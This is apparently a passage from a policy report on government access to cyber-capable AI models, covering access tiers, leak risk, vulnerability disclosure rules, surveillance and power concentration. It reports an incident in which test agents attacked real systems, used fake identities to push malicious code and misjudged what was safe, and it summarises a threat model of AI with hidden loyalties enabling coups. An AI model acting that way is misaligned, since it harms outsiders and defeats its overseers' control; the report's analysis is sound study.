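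Criminals' use of these models is less clear. Aspen Digital lists two early cases. In May, Google stopped an attacker with a zero-day exploit that Google believed AI had helped develop, and in July the security company Sysdig described a ransomware attack that an AI agent had carried out from start to finish. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, still saw no increase in the use of zero-days in September. He thought ordinary criminals did not need new flaws while years-old ones kept working.

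A month later, so many critical flaws came to light at once that people began to speak of "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, saw this as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. But a wave of disclosures mainly shows that people, including defenders, are finding flaws.

If Sanabria is right, a small public body gains more from installing old patches than from getting the newest permissive model. That weakens the case for the most ambitious version of broad access, but many small bodies still need help finding the old, unpatched flaws in their systems. An ordinary publicly available model can often provide that help.

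### The experts' letter

The June export directive suddenly narrowed access. It applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Two days later, more than 100 security experts and executives wrote to National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had signed the directive, asking the government to lift it (PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*).

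The signers argued that the directive could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them, according to AP's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026). Good evidence supports this, because hostile states had alternatives to Fable 5. Days later, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which two security firms found was about as good as leading American models at finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

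The letter is weaker evidence about how many public bodies should have a permissive model. Fable 5 was a public model with safeguards, and the directive sorted users by nationality, which is a poor guide to whether someone can be trusted with a security tool. AI Village, which helped draft the letter, accepts in *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026) that nations may regulate AI companies and asks for "a more grounded and transparent process". A person could sign the letter and still want to limit Mythos 5 to 50 organisations. Some signers also ran security companies, which are likely customers for such models.

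### The Mythos Preview leak

Narrow access did not keep unauthorized users out of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. A small group that met in a private online chat started using the model on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, they got in through the systems of one of Anthropic's contractors.

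Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one member of the group worked for a contractor and already had some access. The group then guessed where the model was, using information about Anthropic's habits that hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up that helps train AI models. The group did not use Mythos Preview for cyberattacks, but it still had access when Bloomberg's report came out about two weeks later.

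*Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) quotes Anthropic telling reporters that it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access". This suggests that Anthropic may have learned of the intruders from outside the company. The group apparently launched no attacks, so filters that look for attacks would have had little to detect. Anthropic found no sign that its core systems were affected. It does not appear to have said when it cut off the group's access.

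Both sides can cite this episode. Supporters of narrow access can argue that if a programme with a few dozen members leaks on its first day, one with thousands will leak more. Opponents can reply that the leak came through a supplier to Anthropic and would have happened however many members the programme had. That is true of this leak, but having more members still increases the risk of others. Restricting a tool to a few official bodies doesn't guarantee its security either, since thieves have stolen hacking tools even from the NSA.

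### An illustrative leak calculation

The risk of a leak grows with the number of organisations that have access. Suppose each organisation has a 0.5 percent chance per year of leaking its access, independently of the others. This figure is invented, since nobody has published a real one. The chance that none of *n* organisations leaks in a year is then 0.995<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995<sup>*n*</sup>.

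| Organisations | Chance of at least one leak in a year | Average number of leaks per year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22% | 0.25 |
| 200 | 63% | 1 |
| 2,000 | Nearly 100% | 10 |

OpenAI had approved about 2,000 organisations and workspaces by September, so on this assumption it should expect several leaks a year. The assumption may understate the risk of large programmes, because they take in more small bodies with poor security. It also ignores shared suppliers. With 50 members, the chance of a leak on any given day would be less than one in a thousand, yet Mythos Preview leaked on the first day. One case can't establish a rate, but it suggests that counting members misses an important part of the risk.

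The chance of a leak is also only half of the calculation, because some leaks do far more damage than others. Much depends on how quickly the developer notices. Suppose that a programme with 50 members takes 40 days to close a leak, and one with 2,000 members takes a single day. On average, outsiders then get the same ten days of use per year from each:

- 50 members: 0.25 leaks × 40 days = 10 days
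- 2,000 members: 10 leaks × 1 day = 10 days

Better monitoring can therefore make up for a much larger membership, but it can't remove every risk. A model like GPT-6 Astra can build a serious exploit within hours, so an intruder who loses access after a day keeps whatever the model found. And if someone steals the model itself from an agency that hosts its own copy, the developer can't cut off the thief's access.

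The damage from a leak also depends on what attackers already have. A leaked account gives them an advantage only while the model is better than those they can download. If downloadable models catch up six months after the model's release, a leak at one month gives attackers five months of advantage, and a leak at five months gives them one. Once those models catch up, a leaked account provides little more than free computing time. But a programme that moves all its members to each new model as soon as it appears will always have accounts worth stealing.

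### When a model exceeds its instructions

A cyber-capable model can also do harm even when its user is honest. In July 2026, AISI ran seven models against two simulated networks, 122 times in total, to compare the networks. As was its normal practice, it had turned off the developers' cyber safeguards and left internet access on to see the most the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how, in ten of those runs, agents went beyond the simulation and acted against real people and organisations.

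Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It stopped the runs within an hour of the first alert, but the behaviour had already been going on for about three days.

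AISI had partly caused the problem, because it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone and a mistake in some of the instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means. But Mythos 5 also broke out of the exercise in runs where it had everything it needed. In Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson stressed that the conditions did "not reflect ordinary use". They were closer to those of a red team using a permissive model than to those of a clerk using ChatGPT, and AISI itself warned that such incidents could happen wherever agents run with privileged access.

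In October, AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) looked at why the model had behaved this way. In the technical report behind it, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, for unsound reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would hurt real people. A user therefore can't rely on the model's own account of what is safe. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

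It is unclear whether newer models are safer. Later Claude models behaved better in these tests, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognised they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI found in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

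A typical county is unlikely to do better than AISI with the same set-up, which is a serious argument for narrow access. But restricting the models to a few experts would not be enough. OpenAI's own staff were running the test that ended in the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more cases in which Claude entered real systems, all during tests by a single evaluation partner. Claude had been told that it had no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had given it one. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

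This risk grows more with the number of agents running and the freedom they have than with the number of organisations. A single agency that runs thousands of agents on the open internet is more dangerous than a hundred towns whose models can read a copy of their code and reach nothing else. Developers can write limits on what agents can reach into their terms. Anthropic's Red Team Access already requires limits on outgoing traffic, which would have stopped most of what happened at AISI. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI stopped leaving the internet on by default in cyber tests after the incident and began to build monitoring that can block an agent while it runs.

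### Middle positions

A government can set a different number of users for each model. OpenAI's action plan rejects both unrestricted release and restricting access to a few chosen organisations, and developers already sort users into tiers.

Tiers make broad access much less risky. Suppose that 2,000 public bodies have a model with ordinary safeguards, and only 50 of them also have the permissive version. On the assumptions above, the yearly chance that the permissive version leaks is 22 percent, compared with nearly 100 percent if all 2,000 had it. A leak from the lower tier may do almost no harm. Users of Daybreak Blue get GPT-6.2 Astra with the same safeguards as the public version, so someone who stole their access could do little that a paying subscriber can't.

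The drawback of tiered access is that lower-tier users will have some requests refused, sometimes when they most need help. A sensible programme would therefore approve a city for incident response before an incident occurs, and let it unlock more access for a limited time. The developer could monitor a few temporary upgrades far more closely than thousands of permanent ones.

Another compromise is to give the most useful defenders access first. The chance of a leak in a new model's first six months is about 12 percent if only 50 organisations have access, and about 99 percent if 2,000 do. The makers of widely used software belong in the first group because their patches protect everyone else.

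It is hard to decide when to let the others in. Downloadable models take about six months to catch up, so a county that waited that long would get no head start. Opening the programme after two or three months would be riskier but would give the county some time to use the model before the downloadable ones catch up. The developer may already have a newer model when the county joins, but being one version behind is tolerable for most defensive work, as the British hackathons suggested.

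Sharing the model's results instead of the model itself adds no users, but it won't help protect an old server that a county has forgotten unless someone examines the county's network. A state could give that job to one skilled team. Fifty teams, one per state, could serve thousands of local bodies while limiting the leak risk to that of 50 organisations. However, each team, like any intermediary, would hold a list of weaknesses that attackers would want to steal.

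Public bodies can also get more out of models that anyone can already use. How much they get depends largely on the harness, the software around a model that lets it run code, open files and keep track of a long task. According to Aspen Digital, the security engineer Niels Provos used a harness with two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, to reproduce findings from Mythos. Reproducing a known finding is easier than discovering it, so this does not prove that the two models are as capable as Mythos.

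Aspen Digital wants CISA to publish a catalogue of useful models and harnesses, along with training, worked examples on real code and guidance on checking results. The catalogue would not put any restricted model at risk, and CISA could open it to every county at once, though a county would still need someone with the time to use it.

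## Offensive use and the flaws governments keep secret

The NSA both defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones, so it can have reasons to report a software flaw and reasons to keep it secret. Cyber-capable models could greatly increase the number of flaws it has to decide about.

### What the NSA has done with Mythos

In April 2026, two sources told Axios that the NSA had Mythos Preview, and one said that other parts of the Department of War were using it too. These first reports did not establish how the NSA was using it, but most other organisations with access were scanning their own systems for flaws.

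Two weeks later, *NSA Tests Anthropic's Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* (Curry, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the NSA was using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft software. The agency was comparing the model with its other tools and was reportedly impressed by its speed. The search may have been purely defensive, since American agencies depend on Microsoft products, but many of the foreign networks that the NSA would like to enter depend on them too. The search helped defenders only if the NSA told Microsoft what it found. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg did not say which bugs the model had found or whether the NSA already knew about them.

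The claim of offensive use comes from a Financial Times report in early June. According to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA, helping staff use Mythos and adapt it to specialised tasks. The Financial Times's sources expected the model to be useful for getting into the networks of countries such as China or Iran, but did not know whether the engineers were helping with any live operation.

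Other outlets reported the story with varying confidence. The headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* names China and Iran as the targets, but the article says only that Mythos could be used against them. Curry (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* that the NSA had begun to explore offensive use, and Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026) treated any use in offensive missions as unconfirmed. The reports are reasonable evidence that the NSA was preparing Mythos for offensive work with Anthropic's help, but not that it has used the model to break into a particular network.

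Neither Anthropic nor the NSA had confirmed the arrangement when WinBuzzer's *The NSA Is Reportedly Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model For Cyberattacks* (2026) appeared, and nothing published since seems to have settled the matter. Helping the NSA hack foreign networks would not have broken Anthropic's rules, because its terms for Claude Gov already allowed offensive cyber operations. Meanwhile, the department was still telling two courts that Anthropic was a security risk.

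Days before Anthropic announced Mythos, Uren (2026) argued in *America's Next Top (Cyber) Model* that the NSA and Cyber Command need models from every American developer because nobody can predict which company will be ahead. Some NSA teams lost access to Mythos 5 later in June, which gave the agency another reason not to depend on one supplier.

### EternalBlue

The best-known case of harm from a flaw kept secret began long before these models existed. The NSA found a flaw in how Windows shares files between computers and built an exploit for it called EternalBlue. It reportedly used the exploit for more than five years without telling Microsoft.

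Then a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained a collection of the NSA's hacking tools. Microsoft patched the flaw used by EternalBlue, one of those tools, in March 2017, reportedly after a warning from the NSA. The Shadow Brokers published the exploit a month later. In May the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread by itself between unpatched machines, locking more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forcing British hospitals to turn patients away. In June the NotPetya malware used the same exploit and did more expensive damage.

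Thieves stole a finished exploit for this flaw, so nobody had to rediscover it. WannaCry came two months after Microsoft released the patch, and its victims had not installed it, which weakens the claim that the NSA's secrecy alone caused the disaster. Still, if the agency had told Microsoft years earlier, far more computers would have had the patch by 2017, and the stolen exploit would have been much less useful.

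The attacks added to public pressure for rules. According to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017), the Shadow Brokers' leaks had led technology experts to demand more openness about the flaws the government keeps secret. In November 2017 the first Trump administration published its procedure for deciding which flaws to disclose and which to keep secret.

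### How the equities process works

The procedure is called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. An "equity" is an agency's stake in a flaw. The Treasury might want a flaw fixed because banks use the software, while the CIA might want to use the flaw against a foreign ministry. *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), usually called the charter, sets out the rules.

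The charter favours disclosure unless the government has "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security work. Agencies must submit a flaw if it is exploitable, neither the maker nor the public knows about it, and the government discovered it after 16 February 2010, when an earlier version of the process took effect.

| Step | What happens | Time allowed |
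|---|---|---|
| Submission | The agency that found the flaw describes it and recommends disclosing or keeping it | "As soon as is practicable" |
| Notification | The NSA, which runs the secretariat, tells the other agencies | One business day |
| Response | Agencies with a stake agree or object | Five business days |
| Discussion | Experts from the agencies that disagree try to settle the matter | Seven business days |
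| Decision | The Equities Review Board approves an agreed recommendation or votes on a disputed one | The board meets monthly, or sooner if necessary |
| Appeal | An agency with a stake can take the decision to the National Security Council | Five business days to give notice |
| Disclosure | The agency that found the flaw tells the maker | Seven business days where possible |

A disputed flaw could therefore take nearly two months to reach the maker, even if nobody appeals.

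Ten departments and agencies sit on the board: the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the CIA, and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Commerce and War. The War Department's representatives include Cyber Command and the NSA's defensive and spying sides. Civilian departments have most of the seats, but no company or independent expert has one. The charter also requires the NSA to keep the records neutrally, which is awkward because the NSA probably has the most to lose from disclosure.

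The board considers how widely people use the software, how much they rely on it, how severe the flaw is and how likely hostile actors are to find it. It weighs these against the flaw's value for intelligence, military operations and police work, along with the effects on American companies and foreign relations. It also has options between full disclosure and full secrecy. For example, the government can limit its own use of a flaw, or tell certain organisations how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw.

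If the board keeps a flaw secret, it has to reconsider the decision every year. An agency that discovers someone else exploiting the flaw must report this at once. The board's members must then start discussing it by the next business day, but this rule doesn't help if no agency notices the exploitation.

Some flaws never reach the board because a classified annex excludes certain categories connected with partner agreements and sensitive operations. The agency that holds such a flaw reports it to the board's chair, but the other members learn only how many such flaws there are. Non-disclosure agreements can also limit what the government may reveal, so a company that sells a hacking tool could require the buyer to keep the underlying flaw secret. *Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile* (2024), an article in the Virginia Journal of Law & Technology, singles out the government's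 purchases of such tools as a risk.

The public learns very little about the results. Every year ODNI must give the congressional intelligence committees a classified count of flaws submitted, excluded and disclosed, as Zetter explains in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. Only a short appendix is unclassified. According to ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, of which 29 were new submissions and ten were flaws it had kept in earlier years. The number it kept is secret, so outsiders can't calculate the share it discloses.

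ODNI listed the number of those flaws known to have been patched as "unknown". This is surprising because the charter expects an agency that discloses a flaw to follow up with the maker. Figures for later years do not appear to be public.

### When a commercial model finds the flaw

The charter predates cyber-capable models, but its wording covers some of their findings. It applies to all government staff and contractors and does not distinguish between flaws found by hand and flaws found by software. If an NSA analyst uses Mythos to find an exploitable flaw in Windows that Microsoft does not know about, the agency should submit it.

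Whether the process applies is less clear when Anthropic's own staff find the flaw. The Anthropic engineers at the NSA may count as contractors, depending on the unpublished terms of their arrangement. If Anthropic finds a flaw on its own and tells the NSA before it tells the product's maker, the process would seem to apply, because the charter concerns flaws of which the government "obtains knowledge". But a confidentiality agreement between Anthropic and the NSA could restrict what the government may disclose.

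The equities process does not cover flaws that the maker already knows about, because its charter treats a flaw as publicly known once the maker is aware of it, whether or not a patch exists. As of November, Anthropic alone had reported thousands of flaws that still had no known patch. If an intelligence agency learned the details of one, it could use the flaw until users installed a patch, and the process would not require it to ask anyone. The same is true of flaws that companies report to the Gold Eagle clearinghouse after telling the maker. This gap was less serious when makers had only a few unpatched reports at a time.

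Known flaws remain useful to attackers even after a patch comes out. *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (Healey, 2026) reports that organisations take an average of 243 days to install a patch. It also cites an Anthropic test in which Mythos Preview built eight exploits from known flaws for well under $20,000. An agency with such a model could often enter a poorly maintained foreign network without using a secret flaw.

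Models also make it easier to avoid the process without openly breaking its rules. A model may produce thousands of suspected flaws, but an agency must submit one only after determining that it meets the threshold. The agency could leave most of its list unchecked until it needed a flaw for an operation. The charter also does not require an agency to wait for the board's decision before using a flaw. With a model that can build an exploit in hours, the agency could finish an operation before the board next met.

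### Thousands of cases

The 39 disclosures in 2023 average about three per monthly meeting. The board must also have considered flaws that it decided to keep secret, so its workload was larger, but most of the flaws still came from human researchers. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed nearly seven times as many flaws in a single version of Firefox as the 39 disclosed in 2023.

If agencies used models to confirm 1,000 new flaws in a year, the board would have to consider about 83 at each monthly meeting. At ten minutes per flaw, that would take about 14 hours, and ten minutes is not long to decide whether to keep a flaw in hospital software secret for spying or have it fixed to protect patients.

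The board could cope by approving recommendations in lists. When all the interested agencies agree on a recommendation, the board's members already only have to ratify it, so they could disclose hundreds of undisputed flaws at once and spend their time on the rest. This would work well if agencies recommended disclosing almost everything, but it would be dangerous if they recommended keeping flaws secret in bulk, because the other departments would have five business days to object to a long list of technical problems, many in software they don't know well. It would be better for the government to disclose each flaw unless an agency argues for keeping that particular one secret.

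Fast disclosure would also add to maintainers' backlogs, so the government would have to rank its reports and ideally send a proposed patch with each.

*After the Flood* (2026), by Jason Healey and Michael Daniel, argues that AI is finding so many flaws that the United States must change how it keeps them for offensive use. Healey and Daniel have both worked on cyber policy in the White House. The security company Rapid7 also wants the government to update the process. The White House does not appear to have announced a revision.

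### How long a secret flaw stays secret

A secret flaw is safe to keep only while nobody else finds it. Two studies from 2017 estimated how often someone else does. Ablon and Bogart, in RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7 percent of the flaws within a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris, in *Taking Stock*, examined reports of flaws in popular software such as web browsers and estimated the rate at 15 to 20 percent.

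The estimates differ partly because they are based on different sets of flaws. People who sell or use exploits have a reason to collect flaws that are hard to find, while many researchers search popular browsers for flaws to earn rewards. The NSA's secret flaws may resemble either set, depending on the product.

Both estimates come from a time when people did most of the searching. If many companies, agencies and criminals now run similar models on the same software, they will probably find the same flaws more often. The table shows how many of 100 secret flaws would remain secret if others found them at the 2017 rates or at an assumed rate of 50 percent a year. If others find a share *r* of the remaining flaws each year, the number still secret after *t* years is 100 × (1 − *r*)<sup>*t*</sup>.

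| Share found by others each year | Still secret after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 94 | 84 | 75 |
| 15% (Herr and colleagues, low) | 85 | 61 | 44 |
| 20% (Herr and colleagues, high) | 80 | 51 | 33 |
| 50% (assumed) | 50 | 13 | 3 |

At RAND's estimate of how often others rediscover a flaw each year, a government could keep one secret for almost 12 years before there was an even chance that someone else had found it. If the yearly rate were 50 percent, it would reach that point in one year.

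The charter's annual review makes sense only if outsiders find the flaws at the lower rates. Under RAND's estimate, they would find about six of the 100 flaws between reviews. At the assumed rate they would find 50, and the board would have to review every kept flaw monthly to bring that number back to about six. Each meeting would then have to cover all the kept flaws as well as the new cases.

Nobody appears to have published a rediscovery rate for 2026, so the 50 percent figure is only an illustration. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws, but faster discovery does not necessarily mean more rediscovery. If software contains an enormous number of flaws, two searchers can each find hundreds without finding many of the same ones.

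Indirect evidence still suggests the rate has risen. In Anthropic's test, Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5, although it was repeating a search already known to work. According to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*, a researcher has also used the downloadable Kimi K3 to find new flaws in real software.

The rate must also vary greatly between products. The NSA and Microsoft have both had access to Mythos, and Microsoft has the Windows source code, so Microsoft could easily find a Windows flaw soon after the NSA found it with the model. A flaw in equipment that only one foreign army uses might stay secret for years, because few others can get the equipment to search it.

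If the NSA found a flaw during the government's early access to a covered model, the risk of someone else finding it would be fairly low until software makers got the same model, then much higher. It is not publicly known whether officials may use the review to search for flaws to keep secret.

The effect of rediscovery depends on who finds the flaw. If Microsoft finds it, it releases a patch, and the NSA loses a tool while everyone else becomes safer. If a criminal gang finds it, the gang can use it to attack American companies, even though the US government could have had it fixed. The table also leaves out the risk of theft. As EternalBlue showed, a thief can take a flaw that nobody else has found.

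### China's reporting rule

China learns about many software flaws from companies. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of software and network equipment to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. The rules also forbid sharing details of an undisclosed flaw with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. IAPS describes this as a pipeline to the state, which either reports flaws to developers or keeps them for offensive operations.

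The American process covers flaws that the government knows about, and no general rule requires American companies to report the flaws they find to the government. Under the Chinese rule, officials learn early about flaws that private companies discover, often before a patch exists. As Chinese companies use better models to check their products, they will find more flaws, and the state will learn of them without searching for them itself.

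If the NSA keeps secret a flaw in a product both countries use and a Chinese company finds it, Chinese intelligence may learn about it within days. When American officials decide which flaws to keep secret, they therefore can't assume that a discovery by a private company in China is harmless just because the company wants to fix the flaw.

In the Atlantic Council report *Crash (exploit) and burn*, DeSombre Bernsen (2025) calls zero-days a strategic resource and asks whether the United States can obtain enough of them to compete with China. Copying the Chinese rule would increase the American supply, but companies already worry that flaws they report to Gold Eagle could end up with hackers who work for the government. Compulsory reporting would greatly increase that worry, and researchers might stop looking for flaws or move their work abroad. Cyber-capable models give the NSA another source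 because it can use them to search for flaws itself, with less need to buy them or rely on companies to hand them over.

### The case for keeping some flaws

Rob Joyce once led the NSA's hacking unit and was the White House's cyber coordinator when it published the charter. In a post quoted in the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017), he argued that the government needs some flaws to use against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked". Suppose a foreign intelligence service is planning to shut down American power stations, and the NSA can read its messages only through a flaw in its mail server. If the NSA discloses the flaw, the foreign service will install the patch along with everyone else, and the NSA may get no warning of the attack.

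The charter adds that the government did not create these flaws and that disclosing them immediately would still leave others for hostile states to find. Both points are true, but they do not show that keeping any particular flaw is worth the risk. The argument that these flaws help the government gather intelligence is stronger, because disclosing them means losing some of that intelligence. But outsiders cannot easily test this argument, because successful operations are secret and failures such as EternalBlue tend to become public.

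More capable models weaken the case for keeping a large permanent stock of secret flaws. Joyce himself said that AI had already overtaken people at finding software flaws, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A secret flaw yields less intelligence and puts the public at greater risk if others find it sooner. Melissa Hathaway wants governments and companies to speed up coordinated repairs before adversaries exploit the flaws that models can find. Schneier (2026) introduced her article in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*.

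The agencies may also run short of usable flaws. The cryptographer Matthew Green argues that software makers could use AI to find and fix flaws before anyone builds a tool to exploit them (Ofonagoro, 2026, *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*). Police forces that buy tools to open suspects' encrypted phones would have the same problem. An agency that expects a shortage has a reason to keep the flaws it knows about secret, even as doing so becomes riskier.

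For now, targets patch slowly enough that agencies can still get in through flaws that are already public, and a model that can search a target's software on demand reduces the need to store secret flaws for years. A reasonable policy would let an agency keep a flaw secret for a named operation and a short period, after which the government would disclose it unless the board agreed to an extension. The board could grant extensions more readily for a flaw in a foreign army's radio system than for one in Windows, which American hospitals use.

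## Concentrated power and how it can be overseen

Rules about disclosing software flaws don't limit what an agency does with the model that finds them. With a cyber-capable model, an agency needs far fewer specialists to get into phones and servers, so fewer people have to agree to an operation. Its leaders or staff could use the model to spy on their own population, pursue private grudges, reward or punish companies, or help a small group seize or keep control of the country. The right safeguard depends largely on who is misusing the model. An agency's leaders will usually want to catch an employee who stalks a former partner, but they have no reason to expose their own abuses.

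### Spying on a whole population

In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees to watch some 16 million people, and still relied on even more informants. People had to open the letters, listen to the calls and write the reports. Cyber-capable models reduce the work of getting into people's devices, and ordinary language models can read and summarise the data taken from them.

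A rough calculation shows how much AI could weaken the limit that staff numbers place on surveillance. Suppose each of 330 million Americans sends 100 messages a day, a message averages 50 tokens, and a model reads a million tokens for $1. Reading every message would take 1.65 trillion tokens and cost $1.65 million a day, or about $600 million a year. These inputs are invented, and an agency would first have to obtain the messages. But the annual total is less than 1 percent of what the United States spends on intelligence each year.

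Under American law, the government still generally needs a warrant or other court order to break into an American's phone. But agencies can get data more easily by buying location records and other personal information from commercial brokers, and they also collect many Americans' messages while spying on foreigners.

Most of the debate about that kind of collection concerns Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies make American communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners believed to be abroad. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that agencies use it on hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year, and that the government credits it with contributing to more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing. When one of those foreigners exchanges messages with an American, the American's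 words enter the database too, and the FBI can search part of that database for the American without a warrant.

The FBI broke the rules for these searches more than 278,000 times, according to a court opinion that the government released in May 2023. FBI staff looked up 133 people arrested during the protests after the police killing of George Floyd. An analyst also ran a search on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and Justice Department reviewers found that only eight of the names had enough of a link to foreign influence to justify a search. The reviewers found such violations by checking the FBI's search records.

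Many of the improper searches happened because the FBI's software included Section 702 data by default, so employees could search it without meaning to. In 2021 the FBI made employees opt in to searching that data and required a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more searches. According to the intelligence agencies' yearly transparency reports, searches for Americans fell from about three million in the year to November 2021 to about 119,000 in the following year, and then to 57,000.

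The new settings weren't the only cause of this fall. About 1.9 million of the searches in the first year came from an investigation into foreign hackers, in which the FBI looked for possible victims in critical infrastructure. A legitimate cyber-defence case can therefore be a reason to search for a very large number of Americans.

Congress wrote several of the FBI's reforms into law in April 2024, but a proposed warrant requirement failed in the House on a 212–212 tie. The dispute is open again because Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that collection continues under a one-year certification a court approved in March, and that intelligence chiefs asked Congress in November to restore the law. Advocacy groups want a warrant rule and oppose attaching the renewal to the annual defence bill. Goitein (2026) argues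 in *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Explained* that the law has let the government evade privacy protections and that reform is overdue.

Whichever side wins, Congress would also have to decide what counts as a search. If an analyst asks a model for "anything unusual" in the database, the model could read thousands of Americans' messages without anyone typing an American's name. A warrant rule written for name searches might not apply to that request.

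### Officials who misuse their own access

In September 2013 the NSA's inspector general told Senator Charles Grassley of 12 confirmed cases since 2003 in which staff had deliberately misused the agency's surveillance powers. Several had looked up current or former partners. On his first day with access, one member of the military searched six email addresses belonging to an American ex-girlfriend. An audit found the searches four days later, and he lost rank and pay.

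Some misuse of NSA surveillance went unnoticed for years. One employee listened to foreign women's phone calls between 1998 and 2003, and the NSA learned of it only after a woman he was sleeping with told another government employee that she suspected him. Some employees confessed during lie-detector tests. At least six cases went to the Justice Department, but none appears to have led to criminal charges, and several employees resigned before the agency could discipline them.

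Twelve cases in a decade is few for an agency with tens of thousands of staff, but the count includes only people who were caught, and the confessions suggest that audits missed many cases.

Those employees mostly searched communications that the NSA could already collect. An employee with a permissive model could ask it for a way into a phone that the agency had never targeted. In the past, the employee would have had to persuade a skilled colleague to help, who might have asked why. But a request to a model leaves a written record unless someone has turned off logging, so private misuse could become easier to catch if someone reviews the records.

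### Access as a reward or a punishment

Suppose two competing banks want a new model before its general release, and the chief executive of one has criticised the president. Officials helping the developer choose its early users leave that bank out. Its rival gets several weeks' head start on finding flaws in its own systems, while the excluded bank has to explain to its customers why it doesn't have the best tools. Neither the officials nor the developer has to give a reason, and if asked, they can cite national security.

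No public evidence shows that American officials have chosen early users this way. But they could, because Executive Order 14409 sets no criteria for choosing trusted partners, and Anthropic and the government jointly review applications for Anthropic's least restricted tier.

The government can also use this power against developers. After the June export directive, Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, accused the administration of "picking winners and losers" (as quoted in *White House’s Anthropic move jolts Congress back into the AI debate* (2026)). His accusation is weak evidence because he is a political opponent and officials had cited a real weakness in Anthropic's safeguards. The dispute over the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk designation of Anthropic offers better evidence, but the courts disagreed about the motive. One found illegal retaliation, and another found an ordinary disagreement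 about a contract. A company quietly left off a classified list has little chance of proving a motive when two courts with thousands of pages of evidence can't agree on one.

### Seizing or keeping power

A person who wants to take over a country needs other people's help. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev, but commanders refused to storm the parliament building in Moscow, and the coup collapsed within three days. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this protection by doing the work of the soldiers and officials who might refuse. They describe three ways in which a small group could come to control such systems:

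- A head of state or company chief could have AI systems built to obey one person, whatever the law requires.
- Someone could train a hidden loyalty into a model. The model would behave normally in tests and serve its real master later, perhaps after governments and armies had come to depend on it.
- A few people could have sole use of the strongest systems for planning, persuasion, weapons design and hacking, while everyone who might stop them had weaker ones.

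Cyber-capable models could concentrate power most directly if only one group could use them. A group that could break into the army's communications might send false orders or learn which generals were loyal. It could also read the opposition's messages, which would help a government already in office stay there.

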